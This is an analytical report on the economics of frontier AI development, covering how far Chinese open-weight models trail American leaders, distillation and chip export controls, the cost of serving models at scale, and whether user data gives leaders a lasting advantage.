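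K3 did less well on other tests. A joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* also points out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that these models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. K3 seems to have maintained China's position without narrowing the gap much, except in a few popular uses.

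K3 wasn't especially cheap either. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost about as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at $1.04, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. Followers may therefore have to give up much of their price advantage to get closer to the frontier.

Three days after K3's release, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters to K3's 2.8 trillion, according to Tunguz (2026). A second model of this size makes it harder for any one follower to raise its prices, though it doesn't change a measure that tracks only the best open model.

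### What a follower saves

| Source of saving | How long it lasts | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Until better methods replace them | Leaders, by publishing less |
| Staff who move | Until their knowledge goes out of date | Leaders, partly, with higher pay |
| Knowing which approaches work | For that generation of models | Almost nobody, since a product's release shows that it can be done |
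| Cheaper chips | As long as the follower can buy or rent them | Governments, through export controls |
| Better algorithms | Permanently, once known | Leaders, for a time, through secrecy |
| Distillation (training on another model's outputs) | Until the leader releases a better model | Leaders, by restricting access |

A follower keeps what it has learned, but it needs fresh access to chips and to the leaders' models for each new generation. Efforts to block imitation therefore work mainly by limiting that access.

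DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, is the best-known example of a cheap follower. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training the released model at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. That figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek acknowledged, earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at the three developers that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's full compute bill was between $25 million and $60 million. Goldstein and Salib's claim that anyone could now match V3 for $5 million holds only for someone who already has a working training recipe.

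V3 was still much cheaper to train than earlier models of its quality. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than a sixth of the compute of the original GPT-4, which was 21 months older, and it scored higher on the index. That is close to an ordinary rate of progress. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls about sixfold in 21 months.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

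In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways for such compute-poor developers to compete: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and using the leaders' models. Each can close the gap only if it helps compute-poor developers more than compute-rich ones, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

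Epoch AI thinks companies with more compute are probably better placed to invent new methods. Testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, and leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Transformers and reasoning models both came from compute-rich companies. But a shortage of compute may also encourage invention, because less is lost if a risky new design fails on a small run, while a leader with an enormous run at stake may prefer a proven recipe.

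Copying can be quick. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. But even a developer that learned the whole recipe on release day might need three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was already about that long, at 93 days, so learning the recipe sooner may not shorten the lag much further. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

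Distillation is the most promising of the three because it mainly helps the developer that is behind. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the outputs of its R1 model. According to Epoch AI, matching those models' scores without distillation would have taken several times more compute on a graduate-level science test and roughly hundreds of times more on a mathematics test. Savings across a broad range of abilities seem smaller, perhaps several-fold. Distillation requires a modest amount of text. R1's outputs came to about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude, if Anthropic's accusation is correct.

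Small models lose much of the original model's ability in distillation. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers targeted and worse on other tasks. A model that has to reason through long tasks still needs training by trial and error, and the follower must build its own environments for that training.

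Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, though it calls this guess weak. The leaders would keep their edge in large experiments, pay and the number of AI systems they can put to work on research. Mozilla's figures suggest that this edge matters most on long tasks. A 4.4-month lag means the best closed models can finish tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can.

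### Better algorithms for bigger budgets

The eight-month halving that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill (2025) argues that compute and measured efficiency rose together, and that correcting for this might reduce the total about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1-fold a year, and attributed the rest to better data, smaller innovations or errors in their own extrapolation. Their study stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Ho and Berg (2025) think reasoning models were worth another tenfold increase in training compute, though they cost more to run.

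Small developers have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues think the total improvement for a tiny run of 10^16 operations may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that a decade of cheaper hardware would provide.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme formula to show how a follower can know every detail of a better algorithm and still lack the compute to benefit from it. In the formula, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose a leader has T = 100, a follower has T = 10, and A rises from 10 to 100 for both. The leader's capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000, while the follower's stays at 100 because its T is still 10.

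The real effect is milder. Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates imply that a developer with ten times the compute gets about 2.2 times as large a saving from the transformer, so a tenfold gap in compute matters as much as a 22-fold gap did under the older design. Leaders are also more likely to find such methods. An idea that helps only at scale may look useless in a small experiment, so a developer with little compute could discard a method as important as the transformer.

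This may not continue. Ho and colleagues tested for the same effect in historical data and judged it negligible, though Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments are more direct evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. If so, followers that can't get more chips would have good reason to look for improvements that don't depend on larger budgets, and might find them. Main followers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are also large by historical standards. They train at scales where the transformer's advantage is already very large, so scale-dependent progress probably does less to shut them out than to shut out universities and start-ups.

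### Blocking distillation and chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to stop rivals from distilling their models, with some signs of success. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who blamed part of the model's delay on increasingly effective safeguards. If that is right, Z.ai isn't a fully independent competitor, because its rivals can slow it down by blocking distillation.

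It is less clear how much the best followers rely on distillation. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* argues that K3's weakness at cyberattacks fits the accusation. A shortage of compute could also explain that weakness. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3's abilities but falls far short of explaining all of them.

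A leader can't completely block distillation while it sells to the public, since followers could train on any answer it sells. It could keep its best models for selected customers, but it would lose revenue. Followers can also adapt by changing their designs. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, using an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

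Chips are easier to control, though many Chinese developers had been getting round export controls by renting American chips in other countries. According to BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to evade existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. Linked data centres count together towards that amount. Providers already offering such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

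Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a close relative of the H100, which would take 750 chips about five months. DeepSeek V4 Pro used roughly three times as much compute, so at the same efficiency it would take about 15 months, not counting any experiments. A follower could still do useful research below the limit, but it couldn't train a competitive flagship model in a reasonable time.

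Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Business Times' sources say the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Suppose each new Moonshot model is three months behind the frontier at release. With releases every six months, the lag grows to nine months before the next release and averages six, while with yearly releases it grows to 15 months and averages nine. The lag of the best open model would grow less, because other developers release models in between and the rule doesn't restrict American developers such as Amazon.

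These are early reports from people with a stake in how the rule turns out, and the US government could still grant licences. Chinese chipmakers may also fill part of the gap eventually, though Epoch AI doubts they can do so within two or three years.

### Whether six months behind pays

A follower needs fewer sales than a leader to cover its research compute. At a 10 per cent markup, Z.ai would have needed about $2.4 billion in sales in the year to June 2025, compared with $55 billion for OpenAI in 2024. Z.ai's costs have probably risen since, but the difference is large enough that following looks like a viable business if customers will pay for a follower's models.

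Customers have little reason to insist on the newest model for short and routine work. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. But a follower has to compete for this work with other followers, and anyone can host an open-weight model without its developer's help. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a hosting company, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Much of the income from a popular open model may therefore go to companies that paid nothing to train it.

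Some customers need to run a model on their own machines, for privacy or so that nobody can change or withdraw it. Such a hospital or foreign ministry may be unable to use the leading closed models at all, so a six-month lag behind those models matters little. It is uncertain how much these customers would pay the developer rather than whoever installs the model.

Being six months behind is a serious handicap when customers have very long tasks or are competing with an adversary, such as a bank defending itself against attackers who have newer models. But the range of work that followers' models can do keeps growing. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. A follower's prospects improve if customers' needs grow more slowly than the models' capabilities.

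So far followers earn much less than leaders. In Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together have about 10 per cent of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Part of the Chinese firms' revenue comes indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, which suggests that some followers need another business to support their models. The revenue gap also reflects the Chinese market and limited computing power, so it doesn't show the effect of being behind on its own.

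Company accounts could largely settle whether a developer can support itself while six months behind the leaders. Z.ai and MiniMax are already listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot has reportedly told investors it plans to list there too. If their sales of models and services cover both research and serving for a few years, without help from investors or a parent company, then six months behind is close enough. Revenue figures for each of the leaders' models would also help. For example, a sharp fall in Opus 4.8's sales after Kimi K3's release would show that customers were willing to switch to a follower once it was good enough. The chip rule may provide another test. If it pushes Chinese models from six months behind to twelve, the customers who leave will be those for whom the extra six months mattered.

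## Whether serving more users lowers the cost of each answer

Fireworks and similar hosting companies have no training costs to recover, but they can survive only if they run open-weight models about as cheaply as the large developers run their own. Whether they can do so depends on economies of scale in serving, which the engineering method can estimate fairly well.

### Why it pays to answer many requests at once

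A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights (its trained parameters) from memory. If the weights take up 100 GB and the memory delivers 10 TB a second, each step takes 10 milliseconds, so a single request yields 100 tokens a second. But chips can process many requests together, which is called batching, and then one reading of the weights produces a token for every request in progress. With 100 requests, the same chips yield nearly 10,000 tokens a second.

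Three Nvidia H100 chips have about this much memory speed. The table assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour, short requests and ideal conditions.

| Requests at once | Time per step | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 100 | $16.67 |
| 10 | 10 ms | 100 | 1,000 | $1.67 |
| 100 | 10 ms | 100 | 10,000 | $0.17 |
| 300 | 10 ms | 100 | 30,000 | $0.06 |
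| 1,000 | 33 ms | 30 | 30,000 | $0.06 |

The saving stops at 300 requests because the chips then spend as long on arithmetic as on reading the weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for this point:

b* = pC/(2B).

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, C is the number of operations the chips can do per second, and B is the number of bytes they can read per second. The formula includes a 2 because each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition. In the example, p is 1, C is 6 × 10^15, and B is 10^13.

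Past b*, a bigger batch makes every user wait longer without lowering the cost per token, so the provider should start a second copy of the model on other chips. A firm with 3,000 simultaneous requests runs ten copies and pays the same per token as a firm that runs one copy for 300. In serving, therefore, cost per token stops falling as the firm grows, as Bain found for unit costs in factories, whereas training has no such flat range.

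### Memory and delay

Real batches are usually less efficient than this. The model keeps a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, and has to read it again for every new token. Requests can share the weights but not these caches. If each request in the example had a cache of 1 GB, 100 requests would add another 100 GB of reading to each step and halve the output to 5,000 tokens a second. The three chips have 240 GB of memory, so they could hold only 140 such caches alongside the weights.

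Each new token requires rereading everything before it, so the total amount of rereading grows with roughly the square of an answer's length. *SnowballCost* (2026) measured the effect on two widely used serving programs. With short answers, output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous requests. At 32,000 tokens, the gain from batching shrank to 22.5-fold on one program and 18.8-fold on the other.

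Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes a larger case, Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, batching stops helping at about 870 users per rack. With 25,000 tokens, which is typical of coding agents, it stops helping at about 130, because long inputs increase arithmetic faster than they increase memory reads. Long conversations are expensive to serve, but a provider needs fewer of them to keep its chips busy.

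Users' patience also limits batch size. Epoch AI treats about 35 tokens a second as the slowest acceptable speed. Customers who want faster answers need smaller batches, and communication between chips takes up more of each step as a batch grows. In Erdil's full model, which includes these delays, an efficient set-up for Meta's Llama 3 70B uses seven chips to handle 136 requests and costs $0.27 per million tokens. That is several times the ideal figure for a somewhat larger model in the table, but a very small company could still get enough requests to fill seven chips.

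### Why newer models need more traffic

Most leading open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into sections called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. This saves arithmetic but makes batching harder. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models use 8 of 256 experts in each layer, so an average expert processes one token in 32. To give each expert as many tokens at once as an ordinary model would process, the provider needs 32 times as many requests.

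Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, estimate that an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users to make full use of its arithmetic capacity on an ordinary model, and about 4,700 on R1. A server with eight chips has room for only about 2,200 conversations of 32,000 tokens. The solution is to spread the model's experts over many servers and pool the servers' users, so that each chip holds a few experts and receives a steady stream of tokens for them. In tests that Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) cites, adding servers to one such set-up raised the output of each server.

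| Set-up for DeepSeek-R1 | Speed for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 chips, 16 users | 17 tokens a second | $21 |
| 8 chips, 100 users | 6 tokens a second | $9.41 |
| 96 chips, thousands of users | not given | $0.26 |

These estimates from Yuan and Long imply an 80-fold advantage for the large cluster, which is probably too high. The figures for eight chips come from one person's benchmark, and Yuan and Long argue for a rival chip designed for small operators, using prices supplied by the chip's maker. A better-tuned small server would narrow the gap. The reason for the gap is sound, though, so a hospital or ministry running a large model for a few dozen staff will pay far more per token than a commercial provider.

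A company may not need to be a giant to serve cheaply. Yuan and Long put the cost of an efficient cluster at $4 million to $13 million and say that only operators with "hyperscale demand" can pay for one. But that demand amounts to a few thousand simultaneous users, a small fraction of any leading chatbot's traffic.

### What DeepSeek's serving system cost

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of its serving system on 1 March 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The account covers V3 and R1 over 24 hours at the end of February.

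| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Servers in use, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips | 227 on average, 278 at the peak |
| Input tokens | 608 billion, 56.3% of them from a cache |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Average output speed | 20 to 22 tokens a second |
| Chip rental at $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |
| Revenue if every token had sold at R1's prices | $562,027 |

The theoretical profit was 545 per cent of cost, or about 85 per cent of revenue. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* notes that actual revenue was much lower because V3 was priced below R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. The costs also exclude staff and research, so the margin is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek was profitable.

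Chip rental for DeepSeek's system came to about 52 cents per million output tokens, including the work of reading the prompts. Renting the whole system for a year would have cost $32 million. Yuan and Long report that DeepSeek produced its output on groups of 144 chips. It used 1,814 chips on average, enough for more than 12 such groups, so a provider a tenth of its size could have filled an efficient cluster.

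### Spare capacity

A provider needs more chips than its average load requires, because requests arrive unevenly and users won't wait long. If users act independently, their random ups and downs partly cancel out, and a typical fluctuation grows only with the square root of the load. If a provider with enough work for 100 servers needs 20 more in reserve, one with enough work for 10,000 servers needs 200 more, so the reserve falls from 20% of the average load to 2%.

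| Servers for the average load | Servers in reserve | Reserve as a share of the load |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 63 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

Growing from 100 servers to 10,000 lowers the cost per token by 15 per cent. Most of that saving comes from growing to the first 1,000 servers, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves only about 4 per cent.

In practice, users don't act independently. Office workers start at the same hour, and a popular new model draws many users at once. By the rule in the table, DeepSeek would have needed about 30 servers above its average of 227, but its peak was 51 above. Pooling more users in the same time zones doesn't smooth out a shared daily peak. A provider can reduce the peak by selling overnight processing at a discount, as Anthropic does, or by cutting quotas during busy hours, which Epoch AI says Anthropic has also done. A developer that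 trains its own models can also use idle serving chips for experiments at night. This gives it a modest advantage over a company that only serves models, but the advantage comes from doing both kinds of work, not from having more users.

### Reused prompts, custom chips and discounts

Many requests begin with text that the model has already processed, such as a long document or the earlier part of a conversation. Storing the results in a cache avoids processing that text again. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens when it could reuse cached results and $0.55 when it couldn't. With 56.3 per cent of input tokens coming from the cache, the average input price was about $0.32 per million, or 42 per cent below the full rate.

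Most of the saving from reusing prompts probably doesn't depend on a provider's size. A coding agent resends its history with every step, so a provider with a single busy customer can reuse that history just as well as a larger one. A larger provider has more prompts to reuse, but reuse between customers helps mainly when many of them use the same application and so send the same instructions.

Custom chips give larger firms a clearer cost advantage because designing a chip is a fixed cost. Suppose a design programme costs $1 billion a year and makes computing 20 per cent cheaper. It breaks even for a firm that would otherwise spend $5 billion a year on compute. The net saving is 10 per cent for a firm that would otherwise spend $10 billion, and 18 per cent for one that would spend $50 billion. Google serves its models on its own chips, which Sacra says can help make serving cheaper. Sacra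 also mentions a report that Anthropic has a 15-person chip team.

A developer can benefit from a chip it didn't design, though. Anthropic has agreed to lease Google's chips and has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. Google can spread its design costs over Anthropic's use as well as its own, and Anthropic gets some of the saving but becomes more dependent on a competitor.

Large buyers can also negotiate discounts, which are pecuniary economies in Bain's sense. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, mlechner argues that companies with their own models have a structural cost advantage over those that only serve models, and lists owning rather than renting chips among the decisions that shape costs. Buying chips or leasing them long-term is cheaper for a firm that can predict its demand. This favours large, well-financed companies, but they don't need most of the market to benefit.

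### How much traffic is enough

The table converts the main technical savings into chips and a yearly bill, again at $2 per chip-hour.

| Saving | Scale at which it is mostly exhausted | Chip rental a year |
|---|---|---|
| Batching for an ordinary model | about 8 chips | $140,000 |
| Batching for a mixture-of-experts model | 96 to 320 chips | $1.7m to $5.6m |
| Pooling, to a 6% reserve | 8,000 chips | $140m |
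| Pooling, to a 2% reserve | 80,000 chips | $1.4bn |

On these figures, a provider that spends about $140 million a year gets nearly all the savings from batching and most of those from pooling. That is less than half a per cent of Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

The estimate applies to one model in one place. A company that offers ten models has to fill a cluster for each, and one with customers on several continents may want copies near them. Frontier models may also be much larger than the open-weight models used for these figures. If these factors together raise the efficient scale tenfold, the bill is $1.4 billion, still under 4 per cent of Anthropic's. The threshold could be higher still for a firm that chooses to design its own chips. Even so, if serving were the only cost, a market of this size could support dozens of efficient providers.

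### Companies that only serve models

Stigler's survivor technique is one way to check this estimate. If serving had large economies of scale, small hosting companies would be losing market share to the developers with the most users.

The best-known hosts are well above the estimated minimum. Fireworks handles 40 trillion tokens a day, about 50 times what DeepSeek handled in early 2025. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* reports that Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks use the same advanced serving methods as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including spreading experts over many chips. Erdil's analysis of 2024 prices suggests that hosts also had fairly thin margins, with the leading ones charging less than twice the rental cost of the chips.

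Serving software is also freely available. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how an outside team nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput on 96 H100 chips at a small cloud company, two months after DeepSeek published its account. Each of the team's servers produced 22,300 output tokens a second, at $0.20 per million tokens. DeepSeek's own servers averaged 14,800, but they were serving real users with longer conversations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. vLLM, another open-source project, has reached 2,200 tokens a second per chip on newer Nvidia hardware.

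This isn't a full survivor test, because hosts don't publish their market shares and investors' money may be keeping some of them alive. Their survival is also no evidence of what it costs to serve closed models, which they can't obtain. But if the largest developers could serve a similar model at, say, half the cost and passed the saving on, the hosts would have trouble attracting customers.

### When growth makes computing more expensive

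This section has so far treated the price of a chip-hour as constant, but in a shortage, a firm that wants to grow quickly has to pay more for each additional chip. Yuan and Long say that the fast memory in AI chips, and the packaging that joins it to the processor, are sold out into 2026 and 2027. New data centres also need large supplies of power, which can take years to arrange. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for serving a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand grow about tenfold. Epoch AI warns that the comparison is very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models in use are.

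Anthropic's accounts show the effect on one company. According to Sacra, its revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. The amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, attributes the quarter's operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of costly short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, though it doesn't mention this ratio. Nolan reports that even excluding such donations and stock-based pay, the operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent, so costly compute was hurting the underlying business.

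At the second quarter's ratio of compute spending to revenue, Anthropic would have spent $8.2 billion on compute to earn the third quarter's revenue of $17.0 billion, but it spent $9.9 billion. If the whole difference came from higher prices on the $5.0 billion, then by a rough calculation Anthropic paid about 50 per cent more for that compute than it would have under long contracts. Adding back the $600 million of revenue lost to price cuts lowers the premium to about 40 per cent.

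Even that may be too high, because the second quarter was unusually good. Analytics Drift reports that in May and June SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced rate for a data centre that costs $1.25 billion a month at full price. Sacra's totals imply a ratio of about 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.6 in the first nine months of 2025, so the third-quarter fall followed a large improvement. Because the ratio covers both research and serving, it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement or the fall.

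The premium came from growing fast, not from being large. Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's plan to set up its own data centres. While shortages last, though, a developer's cost per answer may rise if it suddenly wins many customers, which makes it harder for one firm to take over the market quickly. A rival with idle chips can serve the same customers more cheaply, unless the leader has reserved most of the scarce supply in advance.

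### Longer answers and agents

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, and agents send many requests to finish one job. Batching lowers the cost of each token, but the number of tokens per job can rise faster than that cost falls. Long inputs also make each token more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the chips that could serve 20 billion output tokens a second at 8,000 tokens of input per request could serve only 500 million at 128,000, a fortieth as many.

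The cost of doing a particular job still tends to fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 only 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold. These savings come mainly from better models and chips, which small providers can also use when they are available to buy or download. But customers keep moving on to longer jobs, so a developer's total serving bill can grow even as old jobs get cheaper.

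The case for natural monopoly weakens as serving makes up a larger share of total cost. Suppose one firm could supply the whole market for $100 billion, half of it for training. Three firms would each have to pay for training, bringing the total to $200 billion. If training took only $10 billion of the $100 billion, three firms would spend $120 billion. Dividing the serving among several firms adds little to the total cost because each can reach an efficient scale.

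On Sevilla and colleagues' figures for OpenAI in 2025, three firms that each had OpenAI's research costs would still have spent more than twice as much in total as one firm serving the same customers. Serving's share of costs may not keep rising, because in Sutton's model firms spend more on quality as the market grows.

### Training more in order to serve for less

All these estimates hold the model fixed, but a developer can also spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run, either by training a small model for longer or by teaching the model to reach the answer in fewer steps. The developer then saves money on every answer, so it saves more in total if it has more users. Having more users can therefore reduce the cost of an answer even after batching and pooling have stopped helping.

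Let T be spending on training, I the spending on each answer and q the number of answers. Suppose, following the hypothesis that Gundlach and colleagues cite, that doubling T and halving I leaves quality unchanged, so T × I stays at some constant K. Total cost is then

T + qI = T + qK/T.

The average cost of an answer is lowest when T = √(qK), where the developer spends equal amounts on training and serving. That minimum is 2√(K/q), so a developer with four times as many users has half the average cost, and the average keeps falling however many users the developer adds.

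The result depends on how well training compute substitutes for compute used to answer each question. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, roughly half as far. Ord concluded that it takes 10,000 times as much training compute to match the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer.

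At that rate, √T × I stays constant instead. The cheapest plan is then to spend a third of the budget on training and two thirds on serving, and average cost falls with the cube root of the number of users. Having four times as many users lowers a developer's average cost by 37 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the previous case. That would still be a larger advantage than pooling gives.

Epoch AI doubts Ord's estimate because the charts behind it have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because training methods have probably improved since. If they have, training is a better substitute for compute spent on each answer than Ord thought, which makes having many users a bigger advantage.

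However, the formulas hold only over a limited range. Epoch AI expects that models below some size will lack strong general abilities no matter how long they are trained. Once a model is down to that size, more users no longer justify more training. Imitation also limits the advantage of having more users, because a follower can distil a compact model from the leader's answers and get much of the lower running cost without paying for the leader's training. If the follower releases the weights, every hosting company can get the same savings.

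## Whether more users bring better models and customers who stay

A large user base could help a developer even if it did not lower the cost of an answer. The developer may be able to use conversations and coding sessions to improve its next model. People who are used to one assistant may also not bother to try another, which would let the developer keep customers even if its product were no better than its rivals'. The evidence for these two effects is quite different.

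### When a data loop favours the leader

A data feedback loop favours the leader only if the data improves the product in ways customers care about, rivals cannot get equivalent data another way, and the improvement continues beyond the volume of data that smaller firms can collect. Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Who will provide AI to the world?* (2023) that users must also notice the improvement soon enough for it to attract more users. They thought that updates every few weeks, as ChatGPT and Google's Bard then received, might be too slow.

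Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that compete on price in every period. A customer values firm i's product at

sᵢ + fᵢ(Nᵢ),

where sᵢ is its value before any learning, Nᵢ is the number of past periods in which the firm has served the market, and fᵢ rises with Nᵢ up to some maximum. Winning customers today makes the product better tomorrow, so a firm may sell below cost to get them.

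Suppose the incumbent's product is worth $12 a month to each customer and would not improve with more data. The entrant's is worth $10, but a month of serving customers would raise that to $15. The entrant can win the market by charging $2 less than cost for one month, and can then charge up to $3 more than cost. The incumbent gains nothing by matching the offer, because its product would be no better after the extra month and it would face the same offer again. A firm with less data can therefore overtake one with more if it is better at learning from new data.

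The advantage from having more users also depends on whether a product learns from all of them together or from each one separately. Traffic reports in Google Maps get better for everyone when more people drive with the app. A smart thermostat mostly learns the habits of its own household, which makes that household less likely to switch but doesn't help the maker win other households. Hagiu and Wright find that firms are best protected from competitors when their products learn in both ways. Customers then want the service they expect others to choose, since they will be reluctant to leave it later. An AI assistant that remembers its user and also improves from everyone's conversations could fit this description.

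In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright add that rivals can sometimes copy an improvement without having the data behind it. Distillation lets AI developers do this. Old data may also be the wrong kind. The founder of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email, said that Google's vast store of emails and calendars contained no examples of a person negotiating with a software agent. Google's search records may be similarly unhelpful for training agents today.

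### Sales forecasts and search results

Amazon's sales forecasts are one of the few cases where researchers have measured returns to data inside a large company. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) studied how forecast accuracy changed with the number of products, N, and the number of periods a product had been on sale, T. Statistical theory suggested the relative error would fall in line with 1/√N + 1/√T, so quadrupling either number would halve its part of the error. Forecasts improved with longer histories, but adding products made almost no difference.

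A new retailer would therefore start with worse forecasts than Amazon's and catch up over time, even if it sold far fewer products. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist, and the company has an interest in showing that its size gives it little advantage from data. Sales forecasts are also a much narrower product than a language model, which could in principle learn something about law from a conversation about tax.

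Search engines are a closer comparison. Hagiu and Wright cite a 2018 study by Schaefer and colleagues, which found that results improve with more data on earlier searches and that information about the individual user is particularly valuable. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Tobias Klein and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varying how much user data it could use. With enough data, the small engine could produce results about as good as Google's before any personalisation. Differences in quality between search engines came mainly from less popular searches.

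The returns to more user data flatten early only for common searches, so a search engine with more users can still gain a large advantage from rare ones. A US court found in 2024 that Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in more than 17 years, so Google sees far more examples of each rare search.

Language models probably depend less on such examples. A language model can answer a question that nobody has asked before by generalising from related text, whereas a search engine learns which result to show partly from what earlier users clicked after typing the same words. But the last few errors may be the most valuable to remove. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver assistance, where going from 90 to 99.99 per cent accuracy takes far more data than reaching 90 but creates most of the value. The same applies to AI agents on long jobs.

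### What language models learn from their users

An early experiment suggests that developers need little human feedback to make a model much more useful. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. They took most of the requests from users of OpenAI's service, but hired about 40 people to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. People preferred answers from the trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training used tens of thousands of requests, which a well-funded newcomer could collect or commission.

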